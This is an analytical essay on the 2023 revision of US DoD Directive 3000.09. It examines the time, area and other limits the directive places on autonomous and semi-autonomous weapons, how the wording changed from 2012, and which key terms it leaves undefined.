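# Time and area limits on autonomous weapons in the 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09

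## The directive and the weapons it covers

DoD Directive 3000.09 is the United States Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers missiles, drones, ship defences and other arms that carry out some or all of an attack without a person steering them. The department issued it in 2012 and published a revised version in January 2023. Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) of that version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that weapons will "complete engagements", meaning attacks on targets, "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within those limits must end it or get further input from its operator before continuing.

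The 2023 version added the area and the "other" constraints to a clause that, in 2012, already had the timeframe and the duty to stop or ask the operator. The directive gives no figure in hours or square kilometres for any weapon, and its standard is what people intend. Several groups help set a limit before anyone fires: the engineers who build it in, the officials who approve the design, the testers, and the commander who gives the order.

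### A policy, not a law

Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) describes the directive as, at its core, guidance to the department's internal components. These include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations) and every other body within the department. The directive is not an act of Congress or a treaty, and it does not apply to the rest of the American government. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. It affects manufacturers indirectly, because the military departments may support only weapons that meet its standards.

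The law of war binds American forces whether or not the directive exists. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow that law.

The directive is policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter approved the 2012 text and Kathleen Hicks the 2023 text, each as Deputy Secretary of Defense. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's existing review process law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

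The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) took effect on 21 November 2012. A change on 8 May 2017 updated organisational titles and references without changing the policy. The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023, partly because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, as Breaking Defense reported. The department's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, also cited a decade of changes in the department and in the world. The 2023 text appears to be still in force. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but no reissued version seems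 to have become public by early December.

The directive does not forbid any type of weapon, but people have misread it from the start, usually as a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, however, called the 2012 text the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous lethal weapons. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) traces part of the error to the directive's ten-year lifespan. Every Pentagon directive has one, but outsiders took it to mean a temporary halt. Some leaders inside the department made a similar mistake and treated the review process as a barrier to building autonomous systems at all.

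Kahn slightly overstates the case in the other direction, though, by writing that the original policy placed no restrictions on development or use. That policy required senior approval for some weapons, and it required all the weapons it covered to keep to a timeframe. The 2023 clause is also a restriction, even though it rules out no weapon by name. Scharre writes that the department now cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

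### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not by how sophisticated the weapon is or whether it uses artificial intelligence. An unnamed defence official told Garamone (2023) that not every autonomous weapon will use AI, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's news story on the reissue.

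An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A crew can launch a Harpy without first choosing a particular radar.

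Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are autonomous weapons that can choose and attack targets unaided but are designed to let an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, which has modes with varying levels of autonomy. In a supervised autonomous mode, the system can fire on incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it.

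The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to an enemy aircraft after a pilot selects the target and launches. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot, provided that the operator still decides what to attack. Writers on the subject often call the semi-autonomous arrangement "human in the loop", the supervised one "human on the loop" and full autonomy "human out of the loop".

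Even apart from the clause on time and area limits, whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend partly on how its crew uses it, particularly when and where they fire. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The 2023 text's glossary calls the space in which the missile's seeker can detect targets once it switches on the "acquisition basket". Such a missile counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the basket holds only the targets the operator selected. If a crew fires too early or into crowded water, the missile may find something else there.

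The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, and not a general class or type of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a given model within ten kilometres has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and a weapon that then finds the tanks itself is operating autonomously.

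The definition is harder to apply when the targets move. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't establish whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, so long as it stays inside the area it was sent to search. An area limit doesn't resolve this either, because the drones could stay inside the area and still attack tanks that were never part of the formation.

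The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons also overlap. The first covers weapons that *can* select and engage targets by themselves, and the second covers weapons *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who can intervene in a mission that the drone could carry out alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The drone therefore looks autonomous in capability but is semi-autonomous in practice.

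Under the directive, a weapon is exempt from senior review as a semi-autonomous weapon only if its users don't intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. The label matters much less for the time and area clause, because the clause applies both to semi-autonomous weapons, such as homing missiles, and to autonomous ones, such as the Harpy.

### What falls outside

The directive's reach is wide in some respects. It covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, and non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, as well as explosives. It covers armed vehicles, ships and aircraft with crews aboard as well as those without. Seven kinds of thing are nevertheless outside it:

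- cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Most of these are easy to understand. An unguided shell does not select targets, a person steers a wire-guided missile throughout its flight, and an unarmed surveillance drone cannot engage anyone.

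A mine can still go off long after the people who laid it have gone, so a time limit would probably matter at least as much for mines as for any other weapon. Other policies and treaties deal with mines, but the directive's time and area clause does not cover them. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it sets no limit on how long malicious code that chooses its own targets can operate or how far it can spread.

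The last exclusion may become the most important. Militaries increasingly use software to analyze intelligence and propose courses of action, and such software is not clearly a weapon system. Just Security finds it unclear where these uses fall under the Pentagon's definitions, and notes that in the war in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon is fired. If the directive does not cover this software, its time and area limits apply to the missile or drone but not to the advice that led to its use.

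Horowitz also said in his briefing that the directive does not cover science and technology work, meaning laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. That exception is not on the list of seven, and the directive's wording appears to cover such work because it applies to "design" and "testing". He may have meant the senior review, which begins only when a weapon is about to enter formal development, after engineers have finished maturing the technology. If so, an experimental drone can fly for years before senior officials examine its limits.

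### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Paragraph 1.2.a, which contains the clause, opens with a more general requirement that these weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept that phrase word for word in 2023. Scharre calls it a centrepiece of the American position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and says changing it would have been very significant.

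Nobody has formally defined "appropriate" levels of human judgment, and the vagueness is deliberate. In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government described "appropriate" as "a flexible term". It said that no single level of judgment suits every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A military might want this flexibility because a ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to react, while a staff planning a drone strike on a radar site may have a day.

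The Congressional Research Service explains judgment as broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander can exercise this judgment before launch and then let the weapon operate without further input. A person can still decide the timeframe and area of an attack even when the weapon will select the individual targets.

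The standard is so flexible that it is hard to fail. An outsider who thinks a weapon leaves too little to human judgment has no fixed level to measure it against. The Senate committee's bill would leave somewhat less room for argument, the Arms Control Association reports, by requiring, among other things, that operators can supervise a system and intervene or terminate, and that the system keeps records of how it selected its targets.

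The 2023 directive gives some content to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring a set of measures. The department must rigorously check hardware and software, test systems realistically, and establish training, doctrine and tactics for each system. Together, these measures must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, stay within limits on time, area and other conditions, and be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

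A rule about when crews may fire would therefore contribute to confidence in a limit, as would a timer that shuts off a seeker. For weapons that go through senior review, paragraph 4.1.c.(2) repeats the clause in slightly different and stricter wording. Reviewers must verify that the system "is designed to" complete its engagements within the limits, so a rule for the crew would not be enough by itself.

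## What the 2023 wording changed from 2012

Both the time limit and the duty to stop or ask the operator date from 2012. The 2012 directive required measures to ensure that weapons complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that could not do so had to "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input" before continuing. The same requirements also appeared among the criteria for senior review, in which three senior Pentagon officials approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The 2017 version repeated both passages word for word.

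Only part of the clause is new, though accounts of the 2023 directive can give the impression that all of it is. The 2012 text already had a time limit and the fallback (the duty to terminate or get the operator's input). When the revised directive came out, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quoted the whole clause as part of the updated guidance, without separating the old words from the new ones. In his line-by-line annotation of the 2023 text, Scharre begins his note on the clause with "This is new". He then explains that the 2012 text had a time limit, but he doesn't mention that the fallback also dates from 2012.

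These are the differences that bear on the limits:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and area | "in a timeframe" | "within a timeframe and geographic area" | Tighter |
| Other limits | None | "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" | Tighter, but open-ended |
| Fallback | "seek additional human operator input" | "obtain additional operator input" | Tighter |
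| Standard of proof | Measures "will ensure" | Measures "will provide sufficient confidence" | Looser |
| Bystanders and other non-targets | No separate criterion | "accounts for risks to non-targets" | Tighter, for weapons in senior review |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not pick new targets | No such rule | Looser |

### What area adds to time

A time limit already restricts where a weapon can go, because every weapon has a top speed. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes can get at most 50 km from its launch point. If it can fly in any direction, it could reach targets anywhere in a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres. A commander might want it to search only a box 10 km by 10 km, which is about 1.3% of that area. Under the 2012 clause, a drone that left the box and attacked something 30 km away after 20 minutes would still have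 been within its time limit, though the attack might have broken other parts of the directive.

Shortening the flight is a poor substitute for setting a geographic boundary. The area of the circle the weapon can reach grows with the square of the flight time, so cutting the flight to 15 minutes still leaves nearly 2,000 square kilometres. To reduce that to 100 square kilometres, the commander would have to limit the flight to less than three and a half minutes. The circle would also be centred on the launch site, which is probably not where the enemy is.

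The area a weapon can reach depends on its speed as much as its flight time. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives figures for two weapons that attack air-defence sites. The HARM, a homing missile, has about 4.5 minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles. The Harpy drone can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles. A circle with the HARM's range as its radius covers about 24,600 square kilometres, which is over three times the area of the slow drone's circle, and the HARM has less than a sixth of the time. The Harpy's circle would cover more than 700,000 square kilometres. These areas are upper limits, since a missile can't turn freely in every direction and a Harpy may spend most of its flight circling one spot, but they show that flight time alone is a poor measure of the ground at risk.

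The opposite case is a gun turret guarding the gate of a base. With a range of 2 km, it can cover at most about 12.6 square kilometres, and an area limit adds almost nothing because the turret can't move. But its crew could leave it switched on for a night or for a year. Over a year, a relief convoy or returning villagers might enter ground that was empty when the commander approved the turret's use. Only a time limit addresses that risk, and how well it does so depends on whether the months of waiting count as part of an "engagement".

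The "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could go further than either limit. They might include a minimum visibility for a drone that finds targets by camera, or a ban on operating in rough seas, but the 2023 text gives no examples. The criterion for senior review uses "applicable" and "parameters" instead of "relevant" and "constraints", with no obvious practical difference. Human Rights Watch, which criticises much of the revision, calls the added area and parameters a positive development. The area limit is the more useful addition because a tester can draw it on a map and check whether the weapon stayed inside, whereas a program office that overlooks some other constraint can argue that it wasn't relevant.

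### "Obtain" and "sufficient confidence"

The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when the operator doesn't reply. Suppose a drone is chasing a truck, reaches the edge of its area and radios its operator for permission to continue, but the enemy is jamming the link. Under the 2012 text, someone could argue that the drone had met the requirement by seeking input and was free to go on. That probably wasn't the intended meaning, since asking "before continuing" suggests waiting for a reply. Under the 2023 text, the drone has to terminate the engagement because it hasn't obtained any input.

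The 2023 version removed the word "human" from the same phrase, which has worried some readers. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an academic comparison of the two texts, argues that the weapon might now get its further input from something other than a human. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", but the article points out that in law a "person" can be a company, which could make its decisions through AI. Scharre, by contrast, takes the definition to mean that there is no need to worry about "bots controlling bots".

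Scharre's reading is much more natural. The 2012 glossary already defined an operator as "a person who operates a weapon system", so the word "human" was arguably redundant from the start, and the 2023 text still requires human judgment over the use of force. But the article is right that the old wording left less room for argument, and the department could have kept the word without any drawback.

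By contrast, the 2023 directive relaxes the standard for testing, training and doctrine. In 2012, these measures were to "ensure" that weapons stayed within their timeframe, but in 2023 they have to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons stay within their limits. Scharre calls this "a softer requirement". Human Rights Watch also considers it weaker, and notes that the phrase appears six times in the 2023 directive and never in the 2012 one. The new wording is partly more honest, because no finite set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. But "ensure" gave testers a goal, while the 2023 directive does not specify what level of confidence is sufficient. Testers would also have to work out how to measure that confidence.

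The revision also softened the definition of "failure". Minimising failures now means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than avoiding all risk by never attacking. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* sees this as a higher bar than before, because the law of war generally excuses honest and reasonable accidents, while the directive now tolerates only an acceptable number of them. That reading seems too generous, since under the 2012 text designers had to minimise failures without any such qualification, and the 2023 text does not set the acceptable level.

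"Sufficient confidence" does not apply to weapons in senior review. For these, the 2012 text required the three officials to "ensure" that a system's design met the time criterion, and the 2023 text requires them to "verify" that it meets the time and area criterion. Verifying is arguably stricter because it involves checking.

The 2023 wording may not have weakened the fallback requirement. In 2012 the fallback was part of the sentence that began with "will ensure". In 2023 it is a separate sentence, which says the systems "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". Read literally, the department needs only sufficient confidence that a weapon will stay within its limits, but a weapon that can't do so must always stop the engagement or get more operator input. This may be unintended, since the sentence is still in the list of things that testing and training are supposed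 to give confidence in. Elsewhere in the directive, "shall" was changed to "will". A Pentagon official told civil society groups in January 2023 that this change followed the department's style guide, Human Rights Watch reports.

### Risks to non-targets

An area limit does not protect the people and buildings inside the area. Horowitz described the problem to the interviewer Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot fires a missile at what he believes is an enemy radar. The missile flies a certain distance, turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, even if that radar is on top of a school or a hospital. The missile could do this while staying within its time and area limits.

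The 2023 text adds a review criterion, paragraph 4.1.c.(3). Reviewing officials must verify that a weapon's design, combined with the way forces plan to use it, "accounts for risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". Scharre calls this an important addition because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target.

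However, the criterion applies only to weapons that go through senior review, which excludes Horowitz's radar-hunting missile because it counts as semi-autonomous. "Accounts for" is also a weak requirement, since a design team could meet it by describing a risk, estimating it and deciding to accept it.

The 2023 version also changed the definition of "unintended engagement." In 2012 the term covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that nobody meant to target, and in 2023 it covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the department will now try to prevent attacks aimed at civilians but not attacks that harm them indirectly, for example by damaging infrastructure they depend on. It probably overstates the narrowing, because both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage, but the 2012 wording did cover indirect harm more clearly. The Pentagon official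 at the January briefing said the change was meant to broaden the definition, but it's hard to see how it did.

### The rule on lost communications

The 2023 version dropped a 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons carried on unmanned platforms, such as a missile on a remotely piloted drone, and the deletion has attracted very little attention. Engineers had to design these weapons so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected. If a drone lost its link on the way to a tank its operator had selected, it could still destroy that tank, but it could not select and attack another.

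The rule remained after the 2017 changes but is absent from the 2023 text. Neither Scharre, who comments only on the changes he considers most significant, nor Human Rights Watch mentions the deletion. The department did not explain it in its press release or news story on the update.

The rule would matter more today than it did in 2012, because jamming has become routine. Horowitz told Schneider that Russian forces were constantly jamming the Ukrainian pilots who flew one-way attack drones. Some Ukrainian weapons can now continue to the target on their own if the link fails in the last kilometre, and they may carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit. An American version would have satisfied the 2012 rule if it finished an attack on the vehicle its pilot had chosen, but not if it switched to another vehicle in the library.

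Nothing in the 2023 text directly replaces the 2012 rule on lost communications, but several provisions address part of the same problem. A drone built to hunt for new targets whenever it loses its link has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption from senior review. Combatant commanders must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in that way without approval. The glossary still lists "communications degradation" and jamming among the causes of failure, so designers must make such failures less likely and less harmful.

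The fallback helps only in some cases. If a jammed drone can't complete its engagement within its limits, it has to stop because it can't obtain its operator's input. But a drone that loses its link five minutes into a 30-minute mission, while still inside its permitted area, may not have reached any limit. In that case, the clause doesn't require it to stop or prevent it from choosing a new target.

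The department could send a weapon that broke the 2012 rule to senior review, so the rule was not an absolute ban. The result is therefore much the same under both texts for a drone intentionally designed to pick new targets when cut off. The difference is that the 2023 text modestly loosens the requirements for drones that do this by accident. In 2012, engineers had a specific duty to design semi-autonomous drones so that this would not happen. In 2023, a weapon's classification depends on what people intend, and a software fault that sends a jammed drone after the wrong vehicle is one of many failures that designers must reduce to an acceptable level.

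Another 2023 change affects what happens when a weapon loses its communications link. Both texts exempt certain supervised defences from senior review, such as systems that protect a base against a sudden barrage of missiles. Scharre explains that the 2012 text required such a weapon to be in the same place as people, who could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops that condition for weapons that defend over a network. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), such a weapon may still fire if the network goes down and nobody is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before an attack, but people could die if the weapon fires by mistake, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

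The directive doesn't state that a weapon may keep firing after it loses contact with its operator. An exempt system must still be "operator-supervised", and a remote operator can't intervene once the link is lost. So designers arguably need to give such a weapon some way to stop itself, but a specific rule on lost communications would have made this much clearer.

### A new limit or a clarification?

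Pentagon officials presented the update as modest. Horowitz spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and, in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, called it "not a major policy change". An unnamed official told Garamone much the same. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that the original directive had perhaps not laid out a lot of things explicitly, which may have added to the confusion about the policy. At a February 2023 event described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Under Control* (2023), he said every change answered at least one question about the original, according to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive*. After leaving government, Horowitz wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive's requirements "make explicit criteria that weapons developers should already be meeting".

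If he is right, the area limit was never missing in practice, because any competent developer would have built it in. But these remarks are about the directive as a whole, and none mentions the area limit. The Department of Defense's press release lists four of the directive's requirements, but not the limits on time or area.

Scharre correctly treats the area limit as a substantive change that rules out weapons "unbounded in time and geography". However, a weapon with a time limit and a top speed was already bounded in geography, as the drone's 50 km circle shows. The 2023 text adds a second boundary that depends on where people intend the weapon to fight, rather than how far it can fly. The two boundaries may coincide, since the directive sets no maximum and a commander could intend the whole circle. If the commander intends only the box, the weapon has to stay inside it.

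The best evidence that an area limit was already implicit in 2012 is in that version's glossary, which used the seeker's "acquisition basket" to define semi-autonomous homing missiles. A basket is a region of space, so crews who kept everything except their chosen targets out of it were controlling area, even if they didn't use the word. Horowitz's missile also works this way, since it turns on its seeker only after flying a certain distance.

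The acquisition basket provision only helps decide whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous. It does not limit weapons that choose their own targets, such as the Harpy, which are the most likely to wander. It also covers only the moment when the seeker switches on, not the rest of the flight. The 2023 text kept this provision and added the area limit, which would have been odd if the provision already limited the area.

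Two other passages in the 2012 text weakly suggest an implicit limit. The exemption for supervised defences covered only "local defense", which is a sort of geographical restriction, but it did not apply to weapons that travel in search of targets. The duty to minimise unintended engagements would also have discouraged building a weapon that strayed far from where its commander wanted it. But if the commander meant to destroy enemy tanks in general, a stray drone that attacked one in the wrong valley might not have broken that duty.

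But the 2012 drafters wrote "timeframe" in both the policy paragraph and the review criterion and did not mention area in either. They are unlikely to have confused the two. An earlier Just Security article lists "a wider search area" and "a longer loiter time" as separate ways to improve a weapon that searches for its own targets. Scharre, who led the 2012 drafting group, also writes that the original language contained only the time requirement. He has an interest in the directive's reputation, but that would give him little reason to point out a gap in his own work.

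The area limit is therefore best understood as a new requirement for weapons that search for their own targets, and as close to a clarification for homing missiles that crews were already aiming into a basket. Horowitz may still be right that good developers had always set an area in practice. Senior reviews might have shown whether he is, but in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through one. The officials in charge of that review had therefore gone more than six years without having to decide whether a timeframe implied an area.

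## What the clause requires and which words it leaves undefined

Anyone deciding whether a weapon complies with the clause must first work out when an engagement begins and whose intentions count. The Department of Defense's glossary defines "operator", "target selection" and "unintended engagement", but not "engagement", "commander" or "intentions".

### When an engagement begins

The missing definition matters for weapons that search for targets, because hours can pass between when someone activates the weapon and when it selects a target. On an "activation reading", the engagement begins when someone activates the weapon, so the time spent searching counts toward the limit. On a "selection reading", it begins only when the weapon selects a target, so a weapon could search for days and still comply, provided that each attack was quick once it started. The definition hardly matters for a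 fire-and-forget missile, because the pilot picks the target before launch.

The directive's wording supports the selection reading. It describes autonomous weapons as systems that "select and engage" targets, which suggests that selecting and engaging are separate steps. The glossary defines target selection as identifying a target or group of targets "for engagement", so engagement seems to come after selection. It also defines an unintended engagement as a use of force, and a drone still circling in search of a target hasn't used force. The glossary does count acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets among "engagement-related functions", but this is only weak evidence for the other reading, because a function can be related to an engagement without being part of it.

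The glossary refers readers to the DoD Dictionary, the department's list of standard military terms, for "materiel" and "weapon system" but not for "engagement". The preface to the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) describes its contents as approved terminology for general use. A general-purpose entry would be weak evidence of what the drafters meant in a directive that has its own glossary and uses the dictionary only for selected terms. Joint doctrine, the armed forces' shared guidance on how to fight, has even less authority here. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* describes it as official advice and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations".

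The purpose of the clause, by contrast, favours counting the search. The United States explained the 2012 wording in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that even an attack on an authorised target could be unintended if the facts changed significantly between the authorisation and the engagement, for example because the two sides had negotiated a ceasefire, and it cited the time limit as the directive's response to this problem. A ceasefire is much more likely to come during three days of searching than during the last 30 seconds of an attack, so a time limit that ignored the search would not cover most of the risk. However, the same passage places the engagement after the authorisation, which is closer to how the selection reading uses "engagement".

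Scharre's view that the department can't field weapons "unbounded in time and geography" also implies that the time limit covers the search, since a weapon free to search indefinitely would be unbounded in time. He was at a think tank by 2023, so this is informed opinion rather than an official interpretation.

The activation reading also has problems. A ship's crew may leave the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, switched on for a whole watch, and it would be odd to call the watch one engagement when nothing has attacked the ship. The result is even odder for the area limit, because if an engagement begins at launch, a missile fired from 40 km outside the area that a commander wants searched would break its limit immediately.

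Both problems disappear if "timeframe" means a period with set start and end times rather than a duration. The clause pairs the timeframe with a geographic area, which doesn't depend on when the engagement began, and a timeframe can be fixed in the same way. The attack then has to finish within the period and area that the commander and operator intended, however narrowly one defines "engagement". The Phalanx can have several short engagements in one watch, and the missile can cross 40 km of sea on the way to its area. Search time counts indirectly, because a weapon still searching when the period ends can no longer complete an attack within it.

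This seems the best reading, since it fits both the vocabulary and the purpose. But nothing in the directive stops a program office from arguing that its weapon gets a new 20 minutes each time it selects a target. The department could settle the question with one glossary entry, and it will have regular chances to add one. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House memorandum of June 2026 orders a review of the directive every year.

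CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software that selects targets and directs drones to them. If the department agreed, counting time from activation would be even less workable, because command software might run for months.

### Whose intentions, and when

Suppose a commander allows a drone to operate for 30 minutes in a 10 km by 10 km box, and the operator, who has heard that an aid convoy is on its way, enters 15 minutes. The clause refers to "commander *and* operator intentions", so the drone has to satisfy both people and stop after 15 minutes. If the operator enters 45 minutes instead, the last 15 would go against the commander's intentions, so the limit should be 30. The tighter limit applies in both cases. The chain of command supports the same answer when the operator's limit is looser, since an operator should not loosen a commander's limit.

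The fallback mentions only the operator, so a drone that reaches the commander's 30-minute limit may continue once it obtains "operator input", even if the commander hasn't agreed to an extension. Presumably the operator can extend the attack only as far as the commander has delegated that decision, but the directive doesn't state this.

The directive also doesn't require anyone to write the intentions down. It does require technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, which might reveal the settings a weapon had when it attacked, but those settings can differ from what people intended. A commander might tell an operator to search a valley until a convoy has passed, and the operator then has to translate this into limits a machine can enforce, such as 40 minutes and a shape on a map. If the operator types 400 by mistake, the drone could follow its settings and still breach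 the clause, because the standard is what people intended. The glossary lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure, so the drone's designers would have to account for such typing errors. Without a written order, however, an investigator might struggle to prove that the commander meant 40 minutes.

People can have the necessary intentions without knowing of any particular target. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomous functions, selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator didn't know of when they activated the weapon. An operator can therefore intend to destroy any enemy radar in a given area during the next hour without knowing whether there is one.

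The time and area limits matter more when the intention about targets is vaguer. In its paper on human-machine interaction, the United States gave the example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. It compared the weapon to artillery fired at an area of land, because the whole complex is a military objective. The boundary almost entirely determines the targets in that case, but it would determine them far less in a 10 km box that contains farms and villages.

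A commander's intentions can also change after launch. If the commander learns of a ceasefire ten minutes into a 30-minute mission, the drone still has its old settings. The fallback doesn't help, because the drone is still within its time and area limits. Operator-supervised weapons must let an operator intervene, but the clause doesn't require every weapon to accept a recall order. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior", but a drone carrying out an outdated order is arguably behaving as its operator intended at launch.

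The government's ceasefire example suggests that current intentions matter, since it treats the attack as potentially unintended even though someone had authorised it. A weapon that is out of contact can't act on changed intentions because it can't receive word of them. The commander can only set a short time limit on the authorisation, so that the weapon doesn't act on old intentions for long.

Sometimes the facts change without the commander finding out. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation, which then scatters. The drones may still be within their time and area limits, but the formation the commander planned to hit no longer exists. According to Just Security, hunting the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target. It is also unclear whether the commander would be responsible if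 the drones then violated the law of war. A further condition might help, such as an instruction to attack only if the tanks are still within 200 metres of one another.

### Weather, clutter and other constraints

Such a condition could count as one of the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". So could a maximum wind speed for a small drone, a ban on entering steep valleys that block its radio link, or an instruction to avoid clutter, meaning surroundings full of objects that a sensor might confuse with the target. A harbour crowded with fishing boats would be cluttered for a weapon that targets small warships.

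A no-fire zone is another candidate. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), an earlier paper for the same UN talks, describes programmable no-fire zones on CROWS, a remotely operated gun mount for vehicles. A crew could use such a zone to protect a school inside the permitted area.

Target type fits the phrase less clearly, since it is hardly part of the environment, though it could be called operational. Designers can use a weapon's sensors to limit the types of target it engages. The United States gives the example of sensors that detect radar frequencies seldom found in nature or among civilian objects.

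The drafters probably did not mean to limit the clause to measurable values, because the word "parameters", which suggests such values, appears only in the senior-review version. A reviewer could, however, check a measurable limit, such as a wind speed of 10 metres per second, more easily than an instruction to avoid cluttered places.

It is also unclear who decides whether a constraint is relevant. The limits depend on what people intend, and a commander who never thought about fog has no intention about it. A strict reviewer could ask what a competent commander would have wanted, but the directive doesn't prescribe that test. In practice, a weapon can enforce a constraint only if it can measure the relevant condition. A clock is enough for the time limit and a navigation system for the area, but a drone boat can't abandon an attack because of rough seas unless it has a sensor to measure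 the waves. Otherwise the crew has to check the conditions before launch and hope they don't change.

### When a weapon cannot keep to its limits

For the fallback to begin, the weapon, or an operator watching it, has to recognise that the engagement can't finish within the limits. The words "if unable to do so" suggest that the fallback applies as soon as this is clear, rather than when the time runs out. Detection can fail, for example if false navigation signals make a drone appear to be inside its area when it isn't.

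If the weapon can't complete an engagement within its time and area limits, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from its operator before continuing. The directive doesn't rank these options, so engineers may build a weapon that always terminates and never sends a request. A weapon that does send one has to wait for the answer before continuing. A drone can circle while it waits, but a missile in flight generally can't. The clause doesn't cover how long the weapon waits or what an approval permits, so engineers have to decide both. The sensible choices are probably to treat silence as a refusal after a set time and to attach a new limit to each approval, since an open-ended approval would leave the weapon with no time limit.

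Without a working link, the drone cannot obtain additional operator input, so it must terminate the engagement. An operator cannot avoid this by consenting in advance, for example with a setting that lets the drone continue for ten more minutes if it loses contact. The clause requires *additional* input, and an instruction given before launch only makes the original limit ten minutes longer.

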